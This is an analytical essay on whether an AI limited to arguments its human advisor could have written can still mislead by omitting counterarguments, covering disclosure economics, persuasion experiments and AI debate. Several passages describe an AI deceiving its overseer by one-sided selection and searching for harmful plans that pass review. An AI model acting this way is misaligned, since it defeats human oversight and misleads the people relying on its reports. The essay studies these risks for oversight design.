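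An honest AI could not mention the corrosion either, because the limit forbids it, so it could only decline to propose the site. A second AI under the same limit couldn't mention the corrosion, though it could easily have supplied the ten missing considerations in the original example. Letting the AIs explain the chemistry would mean loosening the limit, which would weaken the protection it provides.

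Arguments that are each allowed can sometimes mislead because the speaker withholds an observation. *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) describes a man, Charles, who wants to know whether a shop is open. Daphne has just walked past and seen that it is closed, but wants him to think otherwise. She tells him that the shop is normally open at this time, that the sign in the window lists the current hour, that it is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to that day mentioned a closure. All of this is true, and Charles could have thought of it himself. He concludes that the shop is open. An AI that has read sensors and records the advisor has not seen is in Daphne's position, and it could mislead the advisor using only things the advisor might have said.

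### Does selecting sound arguments count as manipulation?

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that people can manipulate others with good arguments. Philosophers often treat rational persuasion as the innocent alternative to manipulation, and Gorin describes the dominant view as holding that manipulators must bypass or subvert a person's capacity to reason. He offers a counterexample. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin counts this as manipulation, even though James never interfered with Jacques's reasoning.

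Breakey's case is closer to the diary. Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her pro-choice position, which she believes is true and justified. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as evidence against it. She leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him, and Bob has no compelling reason to expect this. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*. Anna gives Bob only accurate and relevant reasons, but she also controls what he has to reason with, and she can do so only because he doesn't know she is doing it.

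Breakey considers three defences of Anna. The first is that people put up with plenty of non-rational influence, such as jingles and attractive models in advertisements. But someone can step back from a jingle and think the matter over, whereas Anna has tampered with Bob's thinking itself. The second is that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could look elsewhere. Breakey answers that Bob has no reason to look if he doesn't know that he has heard only one side. The third is that Anna has given Bob a true belief, which is valuable. Breakey allows that this might excuse her in a rare emergency, but not in ordinary life. Anna may also be wrong, and Bob may lose the belief when he comes across the missing facts.

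Breakey makes exceptions. A persuader with limited time may concentrate on the strongest points, but this excuse no longer applies in long or repeated discussions, and a diary is both. Listeners also expect lawyers and salespeople to leave out the other side, so an AI that openly presented itself as an advocate would not be manipulating anyone in his sense. But an advisor would not normally read the diary as a sales pitch, because it is supposed to record the reasoning behind a plan.

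His definition fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because it depends on what the persuader believes and intends. An AI might leave out the flood records only because its training rewarded diaries that win approval. Or it might argue for a reactor it predicts will fail, in which case it lacks Anna's sincerity and its conduct is closer to plain deception. The effect on the engineer is the same in all these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the worry that purely informational influence might be manipulative merely because of which information it presents. That worry doesn't depend on whether the persuader is sincere.

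The working definition of manipulation used so far is influence that changes a person's judgement in a way that does not track the reasons available. This definition also concerns the effect. The engineer who reaches 1,024 to 1 has responded correctly to the ten reasons on the page. But suppose one of the opposing considerations were strong enough to settle the matter by itself. A fair diary would then lead the engineer to reject the site, but the one-sided diary would be the same, so the engineer would still approve it. The engineer's judgement therefore does not depend on half of the relevant reasons. So one-sided selection is manipulation under this definition, provided that "available" covers the reasons in the advisor's argument space and not only those the AI chose to present.

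This definition ignores motive, so James may not count as a manipulator if his arguments really were the best ones and left out nothing important. That seems acceptable for judging Kosoy's proposal, where the concern is whether the advisor's judgement stays reliable. The definition does cover another of Gorin's cases, in which a doctor wants an elderly patient to refuse a treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she refuses. The two statements contain the same information, so he has omitted nothing, but his wording influenced her decision. An advisor could have written either sentence, so an AI limited to what the advisor could have written could still pick whichever one works.

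### Choosing the plan to suit the explanation

So far the AI has selected arguments for a fixed plan, but it could also select the plan. In a discussion of a related scheme for overseeing AI, one participant described an agent that searches through all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal and also looks good to its overseer when paired with a normal explanation. The agent then presents both. Rejecting confusing plans and demanding explanations would not stop it, because the search has already discarded every plan that would fail those tests.

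A low error rate gives little protection against a search like this. Suppose the engineer, given a random harmful plan and a normal explanation of it, spots the harm 9,999 times out of 10,000. An AI that looks through a million harmful plans will find about a hundred that the engineer would approve. It may not even have to leave out counterarguments, since it can pick a plan to which the engineer has no good objection. By choosing such a plan, the AI ensures that the flaw lies outside the advisor's argument space, like the corrosion in the pipes.

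Another participant doubted that such an agent would survive training, arguing that a similar agent that cared a little more about approval and a little less about the malicious goal would earn more reward, so training should gradually remove the malice. The first replied that reinforcement learning in practice does not reliably find the best possible agent, and compared the danger to lobbyists and to spies in films. The other objected that lobbyists and spies know things their targets don't, whereas the overseer in that scheme sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The first conceded that this left him unsure what would happen. An advisor reading Kosoy's diary lacks the overseer's advantages and may well understand less than the AI does.

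Quantilization is more useful here than it was against one-sided diaries, as long as it applies to the plan and the explanation together. If the engineer would propose a harmful plan of this kind only once in a million tries, a 0.01-quantilizer would propose one at most once in 10,000. The AI can no longer search freely among strange plans for one that happens to sound normal, but it can still choose a bad plan that the engineer might well have proposed and argue for it as one-sidedly as the engineer sometimes would.

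## Can a reader correct for arguments that were left out?

An advisor who cannot think of the missing counterarguments may still notice that they are missing. The engineer who reads ten reasons to build a reactor beside a river could reason that every large project has drawbacks and that the AI, having mentioned none, is probably hiding some. If readers discounted one-sided cases by the right amount, Kosoy's objection would be much weaker, because an AI would gain nothing by omitting counterarguments. Economists have worked out when readers can make this correction, and psychologists have tested whether they do.

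### When silence gives the speaker away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a speaker who doesn't care about the truth may still gain nothing by withholding evidence. Grossman wrote about sellers who know the quality of their products, but the reasoning is general.

Suppose an inspector has graded the river site from 1 to 5, and each grade was equally likely beforehand. The AI has the certificate that records the grade. It can show the certificate or withhold it but cannot forge one, and its goal is to make the engineer think as highly of the site as possible. The engineer knows all this. If the AI withholds the certificate, the engineer guesses the average of the grades it might be hiding.

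If the AI kept quiet whatever the grade, the engineer would guess 3. An AI with a 4 or a 5 would therefore do better to show it. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an AI with a 3 would show it too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an AI with a 2 would also show it. The engineer can therefore take silence to mean a 1 and learns the true grade in every case, a result economists call *unravelling*.

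It applies to the diary if we treat the twenty considerations as answers to twenty questions about the site, such as whether the river floods. Each answer is favourable with probability 2/3 at a good site and 1/3 at a bad one, which changes the odds by the same factors as before. An engineer who knows that the AI has all twenty answers can infer from ten favourable entries that it left out ten unfavourable ones, so the odds return to even, as they would after a complete diary. A diary with fewer than ten favourable entries counts against the site. Five favourable entries taken at face value give odds of 32 to 1 in favour, but an engineer who treats the fifteen missing answers as unfavourable gets odds of 1,024 to 1 against.

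This correction gives the engineer the right odds but not the content of the missing arguments. An engineer who infers that something is wrong with the site, but not that it floods, does not know to raise the foundations.

Unravelling also requires that the reader can check what the speaker says. Kosoy's limit does not ensure this, because it allows honest mistakes. If the engineer might have mistakenly believed that the river had not flooded for fifty years, the AI may write that instead of staying silent about floods.

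### Innocent reasons for silence

Ronald Dye (1985) and Hyun Song Shin (1994) studied readers who do not know how much the speaker knows. Such a reader cannot tell whether a speaker who stays silent has nothing to report or is hiding something.

Suppose there is only a half chance that the inspector graded the site, and the AI cannot prove that it has no certificate. If the AI stays silent, the engineer has to average over the possibility that there is no certificate, in which case the expected grade is 3, and the possibility that the AI is hiding a low grade. If the AI hid only a 1, the engineer's guess would be about 2.67, so an AI with a 2 would prefer to hide it as well. If it hides both, the guess falls to about 2.57, but an AI with a 3 still prefers to show it, so the unravelling stops there. The engineer's guesses after silence are right on average, but they are too high whenever the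 AI is hiding a grade.

The same thing can happen with the diary. Suppose the AI has all twenty answers, but the engineer believes it found only about half of them. Each skipped question then multiplies the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.5, because the AI may simply not have known the answer. Ten favourable entries and ten skipped questions give odds of about 110 to 1. Even after correcting for the omissions, the engineer is 99% sure of the site, when the right figure is 50%.

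A little more suspicion helps a great deal. An engineer who thinks it equally likely that the AI knows half the answers or all of them ends up at odds of only about 2 to 1, or 66%. This is because the engineer now takes seriously the possibility that the AI knew everything, in which case ten favourable answers out of twenty would be unremarkable. The correction works fairly well as long as the engineer has considered roughly the right explanation for why the AI left answers out.

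Kosoy's limit makes omissions harder to correct for because it forbids some counterarguments, such as the one about corrosion in the cooling pipes. An engineer who finds no counterarguments cannot tell whether the AI chose to leave them out or had to. The AI may also leave arguments out to be brief. A reader who treats every omission as bad news will therefore reject good plans. Suppose fifteen of the twenty answers favour the site and five oppose it, and an honest AI writes down only the five most important, all favourable. The full set supports the site at 1,024 to 1, but a reader who assumes the fifteen missing answers are unfavourable concludes that the odds are 1,024 to 1 against it.

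In practice the engineer would not know that there were twenty questions, and so could not work out how many answers were missing.

### Reasoning about how the speaker chose

*Filtered Evidence*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, covers this kind of case. It defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, says the reader should update on both the reported fact and the speaker's decision to report it, given how that speaker chooses what to say.

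In his example, a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The same report supports different conclusions depending on how the speaker chose what to say. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and nothing else, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails. If the speaker had resolved to give this report only when more than 98% sure that the coin favours heads, the listener can be that sure too.

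Each consideration in the diary works like one flip of this coin, so the engineer needs to know how the AI picks its entries. The timing of the engineer's judgement also matters. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that each new point from a partisan should raise a listener's confidence a little, because it rules out the possibility that the speaker had fewer points. When the speaker finishes, confidence should drop sharply, because the speaker evidently had no more. An engineer who knows about the twenty questions and expects the AI to list every favourable answer should be about 91% confident after the tenth entry if more may follow, but only 50% confident on learning that the tenth was the last. An engineer who approves the plan before reaching the end never makes that correction.

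Another commenter pointed out that the listener can learn something before the speaker finishes, since people usually lead with their best points and a weak opening suggests the rest is weak too. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models this statistically, treating arguments as random draws around an unknown average that the reader is trying to estimate. If the reader thinks the speaker has removed the worst draws, a mediocre argument can move the estimate away from what the speaker wanted.

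Yudkowsky also warned that people can abuse the idea by dismissing any unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a subject well has probably already heard the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to imagine further ones that would cancel the argument in front of them. He thought heavy discounting was only for people who are hearing about a question for the first time and from one side. The engineer with an unfamiliar plan is in that position, and would also find it hard to judge how much to discount the arguments.

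### A limit on perfect correction

Abram Demski argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that no computable reasoner can follow this kind of rule in full generality. He considered a listener who hears a speaker make one statement after another, and asked whether the listener's beliefs can meet four conditions at once:

- The listener gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a computer program could list.
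- The listener believes that the speaker is honest, so on hearing a claim the listener becomes certain of it. The speaker can still choose which truths to tell.
- The listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1.
- A computer could calculate the listener's beliefs.

Demski's answer is no, and he sketched a proof. The speaker might list every theorem of basic arithmetic, which a program can do by working through all possible proofs. After hearing enough of these theorems, the listener can become more than 50% confident that the speaker is doing this. The listener then expects the speaker to reach every theorem eventually, and believes whatever the speaker claims. So the listener must already give every theorem a probability above 50%, even those the speaker has not reached, and the negation of every theorem a probability below 50%. A program that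 could calculate these beliefs could therefore separate the theorems from their negations. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all of arithmetic, so the four conditions cannot all hold.

The speaker in this argument is honest and follows a simple procedure. The listener may even be able to predict the next statement. The hard part is working out everything that follows from trusting a speaker who selects statements this way.

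The argument matters little for small cases. Anyone can do the calculation for twenty questions and a known selection rule, and an approximately right answer is good enough for most purposes. But the argument does show that no reader can correct perfectly for every rule a speaker might use. The engineer can consider only a manageable number of rules, and the AI may be using a different one.

### What people do when they know they have heard one side

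People correct too little even when told plainly that half the case is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave about 140 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes. Students acting as jurors read a neutral background and both sides' arguments, then voted for one side. The others read the background with one side's arguments or neither side's, and guessed how many of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff. For each case, the instructions reminded them that the jurors had more information.

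Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes on average, and those who read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. Jurors, who read both sides, guessed 11.3. The students who read one side were also more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number averaged 10.4 votes wide, against 11.1 for the jurors. But they were no more accurate than the jurors, and those who read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate.

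This design is close to Kosoy's diary, because the students could have written the missing arguments themselves. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and Brenner and colleagues designed them to be easy to predict from it. An engineer facing an unfamiliar reactor would find the missing arguments harder to predict. The bias was largest when the jurors split evenly and both sides had persuasive arguments, as in the reactor example.

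Longer arguments did not help. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors playing trial lawyers argue two of the same cases, with each lawyer speaking for nearly four minutes. After hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer, students guessed 12.6 votes on average, compared with 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's, a gap of 4.9. The written versions of those two cases had produced an average gap of about 3.6.

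Asking readers about the missing arguments did help. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 Stanford students one side of each of two cases, and asked half of them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 7.1 votes among students who went straight to the prediction, and 2.7 among those who answered the question first. On average, students who were asked expected the other side to be only slightly weaker, so they had a sensible opinion of the arguments they had not seen but didn't use it until asked.

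The designer of a diary could easily do the same by making the advisor answer that question before approving any plan. It would probably work less well there. The students had a neutral background from which to judge the unseen side, but in the diary the AI may write the background too. The students were also predicting other people's votes in ordinary legal disputes, which is easier than estimating how many unknown things could go wrong with a reactor.

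Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow describe a "weak evidence effect", in which people given weak evidence for a prediction can rate it as less likely than people given no evidence do (Brown University, 2011). In one example, the prediction is that hybrid and electric cars will be widely used, and the weak evidence is a $250 tax credit. The drop resembles the rational discounting described above, but it may have another cause, since nobody in the example has an interest in hiding anything. Either way, an AI could avoid the effect by leaving out its weak arguments.

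Jin, Luca and Martin tested unravelling more directly, with a game in which a sender can disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), they report that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. In theory, receivers should have made this pointless by treating silence as bad news, but many were not suspicious enough. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. An AI that models its advisor well would be in a similar position to these senders.

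Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when people did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to distrust silence if they repeatedly find out what was left out. The engineer has little chance to learn this way on the job, because a reactor takes years to build and the errors that matter most to Kosoy can't be undone. It might help to practise beforehand on diaries whose omissions the designer already knows and reveals afterwards. A VoxEU column about voluntary disclosure recommends something similar for shoppers, saying that policymakers should help them "understand the sound of silence".

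### How far one-sided AI arguments move people

The arguments in these experiments were only a few paragraphs or a few minutes long, and an AI can produce far more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. They instructed each model to argue for an assigned side of one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

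Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the sympathetic questioning that canvassers call deep canvassing, worked less well than either. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That estimate is based on only a handful of strategies, and the correlation behind it could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

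A written diary is probably less persuasive than a conversation. The same study included 200-word messages from two of the models. Conversations with those models moved people 41% and 52% further than the messages did, which implies that the messages moved people about 7 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change.

All these shifts are much smaller than the engineer's in the worked example. Many adults have already heard something from both sides of a political issue, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An engineer who knows little about a plan and reads about it for weeks has less information to weigh against the AI's case. The political results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in Kosoy's setting, but they do suggest that presenting many supporting facts works better than the subtler techniques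 people tend to worry about.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested selection directly. At every turn, they generated at least twelve possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Selecting among replies the models might have given anyway had a measurable but modest effect, adding 2.3 points for open-source models and only about 0.6 for commercial ones. Choosing the best of twelve replies can make any particular reply at most twelve times as likely as before, so the method resembles a mild quantilizer that works on one entry at a time.

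Tailoring the arguments to the listener had even less effect, adding 0.4 points on average. This slightly eases the fear that an AI will choose entries to suit a particular engineer's blind spots. But these models were given only a person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it, and a few facts such as age and political party. An AI that obeys Kosoy's limit would have far more information about its advisor.

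Kosoy's objection does not depend on false claims, but some of the models' claims were false, which complicates the comparison with one-sided selection. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If a model makes more claims and more of them are false, either change could explain why it is more persuasive.

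A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence about volume. It compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about ten UK policies. Ordinary members of the public shifted people's views by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, and the best performers in a persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 after choosing the issues and spending about eight hours on paid research. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a charity.

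The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. So the researchers tested a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. They also brought back 43 of the debaters and coached them with a tool that showed what the AI would have said. The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points. The unrestricted AI beat them by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI did about as well as they did. Its conversations lasted as long as the unrestricted AI's, so conversation length does not explain the difference.

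This makes volume the best explanation of the AI's advantage over human experts. But shorter replies leave room for fewer falsehoods as well as fewer truths, so the result does not show that true claims alone would have the same effect. A cleaner test would hold the number of claims fixed and vary how many are false. The results also do not show that people ended up with worse opinions, because the comparison was with a chat about something else, not a fair account of both sides.

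The tie is partly good news for Kosoy's proposal. An AI that could write no more and no faster than a person lost its advantage over the best human persuaders. But it still moved people by nearly ten points in a few minutes, about as far as the coached debaters did. The diary also doesn't hold the AI to the pace of a conversation. An engineer with a free month could write a hundred pages in favour of the reactor, so an AI that may write whatever the engineer could have written may do the same in seconds. A designer could cap the length, but this would also leave less room for the counterarguments.

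## How would a debate supply the missing counterarguments?

Readers don't allow enough for missing counterarguments, so a designer could instead give a second AI an incentive to supply them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs by having two of them argue before a human judge, with each rewarded only for beating the other. The aim was to supervise AIs on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. Kosoy has a version with one AI, but the original shows most clearly what an opponent adds.

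### How a debate works

Both AIs see a question, such as whether to build a reactor beside the river, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner by an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

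The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to attack a plainly good plan. They can be two copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs do. Using copies also keeps the two sides equally strong. A much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so it would win if the debate ended there. The debater for Alaska then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the debater for Bali replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. A debater who switches to another answer, such as Hawaii, concedes and loses.

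A lone AI recommending Bali would have no reason to mention the passport, but an opponent would mention it to win the debate. Likewise, any other consideration that would change the judge's mind would help one of the debaters, giving that debater a reason to raise it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest. But nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both get the reward.

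The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a lie has to fit everything else the judge can check. Suppose two people debate whether a photograph the judge cannot see shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every new lie gives the honest debater something else to check, until the two debaters disagree about a single pixel and the honest one reveals it. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they think experiments must test the claim for each kind of question.

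For a debate to work, the judge must eventually be able to see some piece of evidence. Two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if neither can show the judge the coin. In the earlier case of Daphne, who knows that the shop is closed, an opponent who had also walked past the shop would help Charles only if they could support their claim with evidence, such as a photograph.

### The reactor with an opponent

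In the example of the twenty considerations, an engineer who read only the ten in favour of the site reached odds of 1,024 to 1. Now suppose a second AI argues against the site, both AIs have unlimited turns, and the engineer is the judge. After the advocate has made its ten points, each opposing point halves the odds, so the opponent makes all ten. The engineer returns to even odds, which is correct.

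If the opponent knows everything the advocate knows, the engineer can take every argument at face value and does not have to work out how the advocate chose what to report.

The opponent also affects what the advocate claims at the start. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simplified debate in which each debater announces a number and then reveals true facts. The debater whose number is closer to the judge's final belief wins. An advocate who announces that the site is 99.9% likely to be good will lose to an opponent who announces 50%, because the engineer's final belief will be 50%. The advocate therefore does best to announce 50% as well.

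In this model, a debate with N turns for each debater always leads the judge to the truth if the answer depends on no more than N facts, because either debater alone could reveal them all. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

Suppose each side has room for only three arguments. If there are ten arguments for the site and ten against, the engineer hears three of each and ends at even odds, which is correct only by luck. If there are fifteen for and five against, the full set supports the site at 1,024 to 1, yet the engineer still hears three of each and ends at even odds. This happens whenever both sides have at least three arguments of equal strength, so the engineer cannot tell a site with seventeen arguments in its favour from one with seventeen against.

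A debate with three arguments a side works better when one consideration is much stronger than the rest. Suppose there are again ten considerations on each side, but the flood records divide the odds by 1,000 instead of by 2. All twenty considerations give odds of 500 to 1 against the site. In the short debate, the opponent uses the flood records and two ordinary points, and the advocate uses three ordinary points. The engineer also ends at 500 to 1 against, because the seven unheard points on each side cancel out. The one-sided diary would have left the engineer at 1,024 to 1 in favour. A short debate can therefore expose a decisive objection, but it may lead the engineer to badly misjudge a case that rests on many weak arguments.

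### Plans that survive every objection

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast program H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and answers yes or no. Here "fast" means that H runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

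With one AI and no opponent, the judge says yes if

there is a text x such that H(q, x) = yes.

This works well for problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them, such as fitting exams into a timetable without clashes. It works badly for the reactor, because the AI needs only to find some text that gets the engineer to agree. With an opponent, the condition becomes

there is a text x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

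The AI now needs a case that the engineer still accepts after hearing the strongest objection to it. One-sided selection works by presenting a case that the engineer accepts but would reject after hearing that objection.

An objection may have an answer, so each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters play optimally, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however long the computation takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE contains many problems whose answers a fast program could not check with help from only one AI.

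One such problem is working out who would win a board game with a limited number of turns if both sides played perfectly. With ten possible moves a turn and sixty turns, there are 10^60 possible sequences of play. A computer could check them one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory, but this would take far too long. Two debaters who disagree about the winner can instead play the game, while the judge checks that the moves are legal and looks at the final position. If the first player can force a win, the debater who said so takes that side and wins whatever the other does. One game of sixty moves settles the question, and the judge doesn't need to understand why any move was good. This works only if the debater with the right answer doesn't make a losing mistake.

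The debaters can also argue over a long calculation instead of a game. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 16. There are six, but one debater says seven. The rules require that debater to split the total, and it claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The upper range contains only 11 and 13, so the opponent challenges the three. The liar splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent challenges the two. After two more splits the liar must claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing by 3. Twenty splits are enough for numbers up to about a million.

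The same method can help when a case rests on many weak points. Suppose the advocate truthfully says that fifteen of the twenty considerations favour the site, and the opponent says that only ten do. The advocate splits the list in half and says that eight of the first ten favour the site and seven of the second ten do. The opponent has to dispute one of those figures, although both are right. They split the disputed half again, and after at most five splits they disagree about a single item, such as whether the river floods, which the engineer can look up. If the advocate had exaggerated the total, he would have to exaggerate at least one figure at every split, and the opponent could follow the exaggeration down to a false item.

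For this to work, both debaters must accept the same list of considerations, and the engineer must know how to combine them. Irving and colleagues say the procedure works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but may not in general. Counting works for the reactor only because every consideration is independent and equally strong.

The judge may need to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. In their method, one debater writes out a whole calculation and the other points to a step it considers wrong. For a calculation with about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to find the step and 3 to check it. Other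 papers, including *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), also look for protocols that consult human judgement as rarely as possible.

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies and do not expect real AIs to solve everything in PSPACE. The results show that a weak judge does not have to limit what debaters can establish, as long as the judge reliably gets the last step right.

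### Opposed interests and a naive reader

Economists had asked decades earlier whether competition between advocates can protect a naive reader. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied people who try to influence a decision by providing verifiable information. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because they can infer that information a party withholds is unfavorable to that party. Competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated decision-maker. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need to know the subject beforehand or reason about the parties' motives.

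In a debate, two AIs would both hold the inspector's certificate from the previous section, which grades the site from 1 to 5. The advocate's goal is to make the engineer think well of the site, and the opponent's is the reverse. The advocate shows a 4 or a 5, and the opponent shows a 1 or a 2. Neither gains by showing a 3, but the engineer guesses 3 when neither shows the certificate. Even an engineer who assumed a 5 unless shown otherwise would learn the true grade, because the opponent would show any lower one.

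Debate also solves the problem that an AI may be silent simply because there is no certificate to show. When the engineer was unsure whether a certificate existed, a single AI could hide one showing a 1 or a 2, but an opponent would reveal it. If neither AI shows a certificate, either the grade is 3 or there is no certificate, and 3 is the right guess in both cases.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises Milgrom and Roberts's condition that, whatever the truth is, some party must want the decision-maker to know it. Rivalry does not guarantee this. In the paper's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy one only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company lets patients find out whether its drug suits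 them, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both do, each sells to 34%, but either could then raise its share to 40% by withholding the information, so both withhold it.

The outcome changes if each company can also reveal how well the *other's* drug works, because it then gains by doing so. In the reactor case, two AIs that each promote a different river and have data only about their own could leave the engineer poorly informed about both. Each AI needs access to the other's survey and permission to criticise the other's plan.

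Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out an opponent's information with useless messages. This is a strong assumption for AIs, because much of their persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. Giving each debater the same length limit would help.

Finding counterarguments may also take work. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which an employer pays agents to gather information but cannot see how hard they try. In that model, two advocates with opposed interests either find more than a single unbiased agent would or cost less to employ. This is a reason to reward two AIs for arguing opposite sides rather than just ask one AI to be fair. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) similarly favors hearing opposed advisers publicly and in turn. In its model, this is the only protocol that gives everyone what they would get under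 full information, withstands collusion, and is as simple as possible.

### Rules for a very short debate

The certificate settles everything at once, but the engineer may have time to hear only a fraction of the evidence. In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein asked which debate rules produce the fewest mistakes when the listener's time is limited in this way. In their model, each of five equally important facts supports one of two options. The listener wants to know which option most of the facts support, but can hear only two arguments. The debaters know all five facts and can prove any that help them, but cannot lie.

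Suppose the engineer should build the reactor if at least three of these five are adequate: flood protection, bedrock, cooling water, grid connection and workforce. If the engineer hears only the advocate and approves any site where the advocate can prove that two are adequate, the engineer will be wrong in ten of the 32 possible combinations, those where exactly two are adequate.

A better rule requires both points to come from the same group. One group is flood protection, bedrock and water, and the other is grid and workforce. Any three adequate points include at least two from the same group, so every good site passes. A bad site passes only if it has exactly two adequate points and both are in the same group, which happens in four cases.

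Adding an opponent does not automatically improve on this. If each AI makes one argument and they speak at the same time, even the best rule makes the equivalent of five mistakes. If the opponent speaks second and can reply to the advocate's argument, the best rule makes three. One such rule says which reply defeats each argument:

- If the advocate proves that flood protection is adequate, the opponent must prove that the bedrock is not.
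- If the advocate proves the bedrock adequate, the opponent must fault the cooling water or the workforce.
- If the advocate proves the cooling water adequate, the opponent must fault the grid connection.
- If the advocate proves the grid connection adequate, the opponent must fault the bedrock or the workforce.
- If the advocate proves the workforce adequate, the opponent must fault the flood protection or the grid connection.

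Suppose the advocate proves that the bedrock is sound and the opponent replies that the site floods. The opponent loses, although flooding matters just as much as bedrock. An opponent who could have faulted the water or the workforce would have done so and won, so the engineer can infer that both are adequate, even though nobody mentioned them. Counting the bedrock, that makes three adequate points.

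People may already judge replies somewhat like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine debating which of two television channels was better. In the scenario, their opponent had just cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. About 69% thought a favourable report on Wednesday's programmes would make a better reply than one on Thursday's, although both days counted equally. Skipping Wednesday can suggest that the opponent's channel was better that day.

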